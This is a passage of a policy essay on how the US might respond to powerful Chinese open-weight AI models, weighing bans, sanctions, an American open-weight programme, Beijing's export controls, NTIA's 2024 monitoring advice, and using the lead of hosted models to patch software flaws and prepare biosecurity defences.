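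Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the House report vague on security. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss problems, which he thinks is probably true of any AI system. He is more concerned that American companies can't compete on price, since US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

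A ban on government use of Chinese models would be fairly easy to enforce, because agencies can require contractors to disclose which models they use. However, contractors may not always know which model a product is built on. Cursor built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and some of the largest American open-weight releases of 2026 also started from Chinese models. A ban would have to specify how much retraining a Chinese model needs before it counts as American.

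Political pressure can influence companies even without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. None of this would hinder criminals, as Amodei argued in July.

### Punishing Chinese developers or competing with them

Some US officials want to act against the Chinese laboratories directly, partly in response to the distillation claims. In July the White House was reportedly considering putting them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". GZERO Media says a listing would effectively cut off access to the models for Americans without a licence. But the Entity List mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, so a listing might limit Moonshot's supply of technology more than it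 limits Americans' use of Kimi K3.

The Manhattan Institute would rather give businesses a better American alternative. US AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The institute would grant that protection only to companies that commit to regularly publishing capable open-weight models, once each model has passed independent risk tests. Its proposal would introduce testing before publication without a general licensing law.

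The institute admits that there may be few suitable models, because a model must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the company's intellectual property. If the best Chinese models become dangerous, an American model that matches them may fail the safety tests.

The House report also calls for an American open-weight programme, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading US models for training. Uren thinks this is much better than only obstructing Chinese models.

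Trade groups oppose restrictions on open-weight models. In December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, saying they lower the cost of AI across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). That is a good argument against a general ban but doesn't settle what to do about a model that fails a safety test. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also rejects a ban, but calls for developers of open-weight models to have the same duty to reduce risks as other developers.

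### Limits from Beijing

A model's weights are easiest to control before publication, and for most of the leading open-weight models only China's government can do that. It has sent mixed signals. President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but The Wire China (2026) notes that he also warned about AI's progress in the same speech. China's commerce ministry has reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about tighter export controls. The controls might limit transfers of weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

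In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets Beijing's proposal for new controls as a reminder that Beijing can stop the flow of models, but doesn't expect it to do so now. If China did, the rest of the world would keep the models already released but might not get the next ones. That could give defenders more time, though China would be acting for its own reasons and might exempt models that other countries consider dangerous.

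### The 2024 advice to monitor

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its report, compares three approaches. Restrictions might keep some dangerous models away from terrorists, but would slow research and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Monitoring would let the government build expertise and respond to particular dangers, at considerable cost. Promoting open models would help researchers and small businesses but make it harder for the government to understand and reduce the risks.

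Since then the evidence of danger has grown stronger, especially from government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Monitoring has produced the kind of warning NTIA wanted the government to be ready for. But the White House's review of new models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, so the government may often get such warnings only after the weights are public.

Restricting American models would also achieve less than it would have in 2024, because so many of the best open-weight models now come from China. The government has better reasons to act now, but it would probably reduce the risk more by regulating hosts and helping victims defend themselves than by restricting what American developers publish.

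### Using the time lag for defence

Repairing the systems that attackers target works against every model, including small models and unpublished ones. The best hosted models have recently been four to seven months ahead of open-weight models at hacking, and defenders can use that time.

A developer whose new model is unusually good at finding software flaws can give software makers early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The software makers run the model on their own code, check the flaws it reports, and write and test repairs. Everyone who uses the software then has to install those repairs. If a machine can't be updated, its owner can replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

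Governments can speed up the repair of security flaws by making sure their own security staff have access to the best models. Members of the House Committee on Homeland Security saw a demonstration of Mythos in May, and the committee wants federal agencies to use such models to find and repair flaws. Governments can also set deadlines for installing repairs in hospitals, power stations and other critical services.

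Installing repairs is often the slowest step. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines received a repair each month, about 6% would still be vulnerable after four months. If only a tenth received it, 66% would still be vulnerable after four months and 48% after seven.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. The brewery could then be in more danger until it installs the update. Automatic updates would probably protect it better than any restriction on chips.

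Defenders gain time if a developer gives them access before ordinary customers, or if chip controls slow down the developers of open-weight models. Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but doubts they can determine who leads in AI. Nobody knows how soon an open-weight model will catch up, so software makers should start as soon as they have access.

A few months are much less useful in biology. When a hosted model finds a software flaw, the software's maker knows what to repair. If a model could help someone design a virus, doctors wouldn't know which virus to prepare for. Even knowing the virus isn't enough, since the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and distribution took longer.

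Governments would therefore need defences that work against many viruses, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and systems that detect outbreaks early. They could also require companies that sell custom DNA to check what customers are buying. These checks could stop an attack whichever model the attacker had used, unless he made the DNA himself or found a supplier that didn't check. Most of these measures take years to put in place, so governments have to start before a hosted model shows a dangerous ability.
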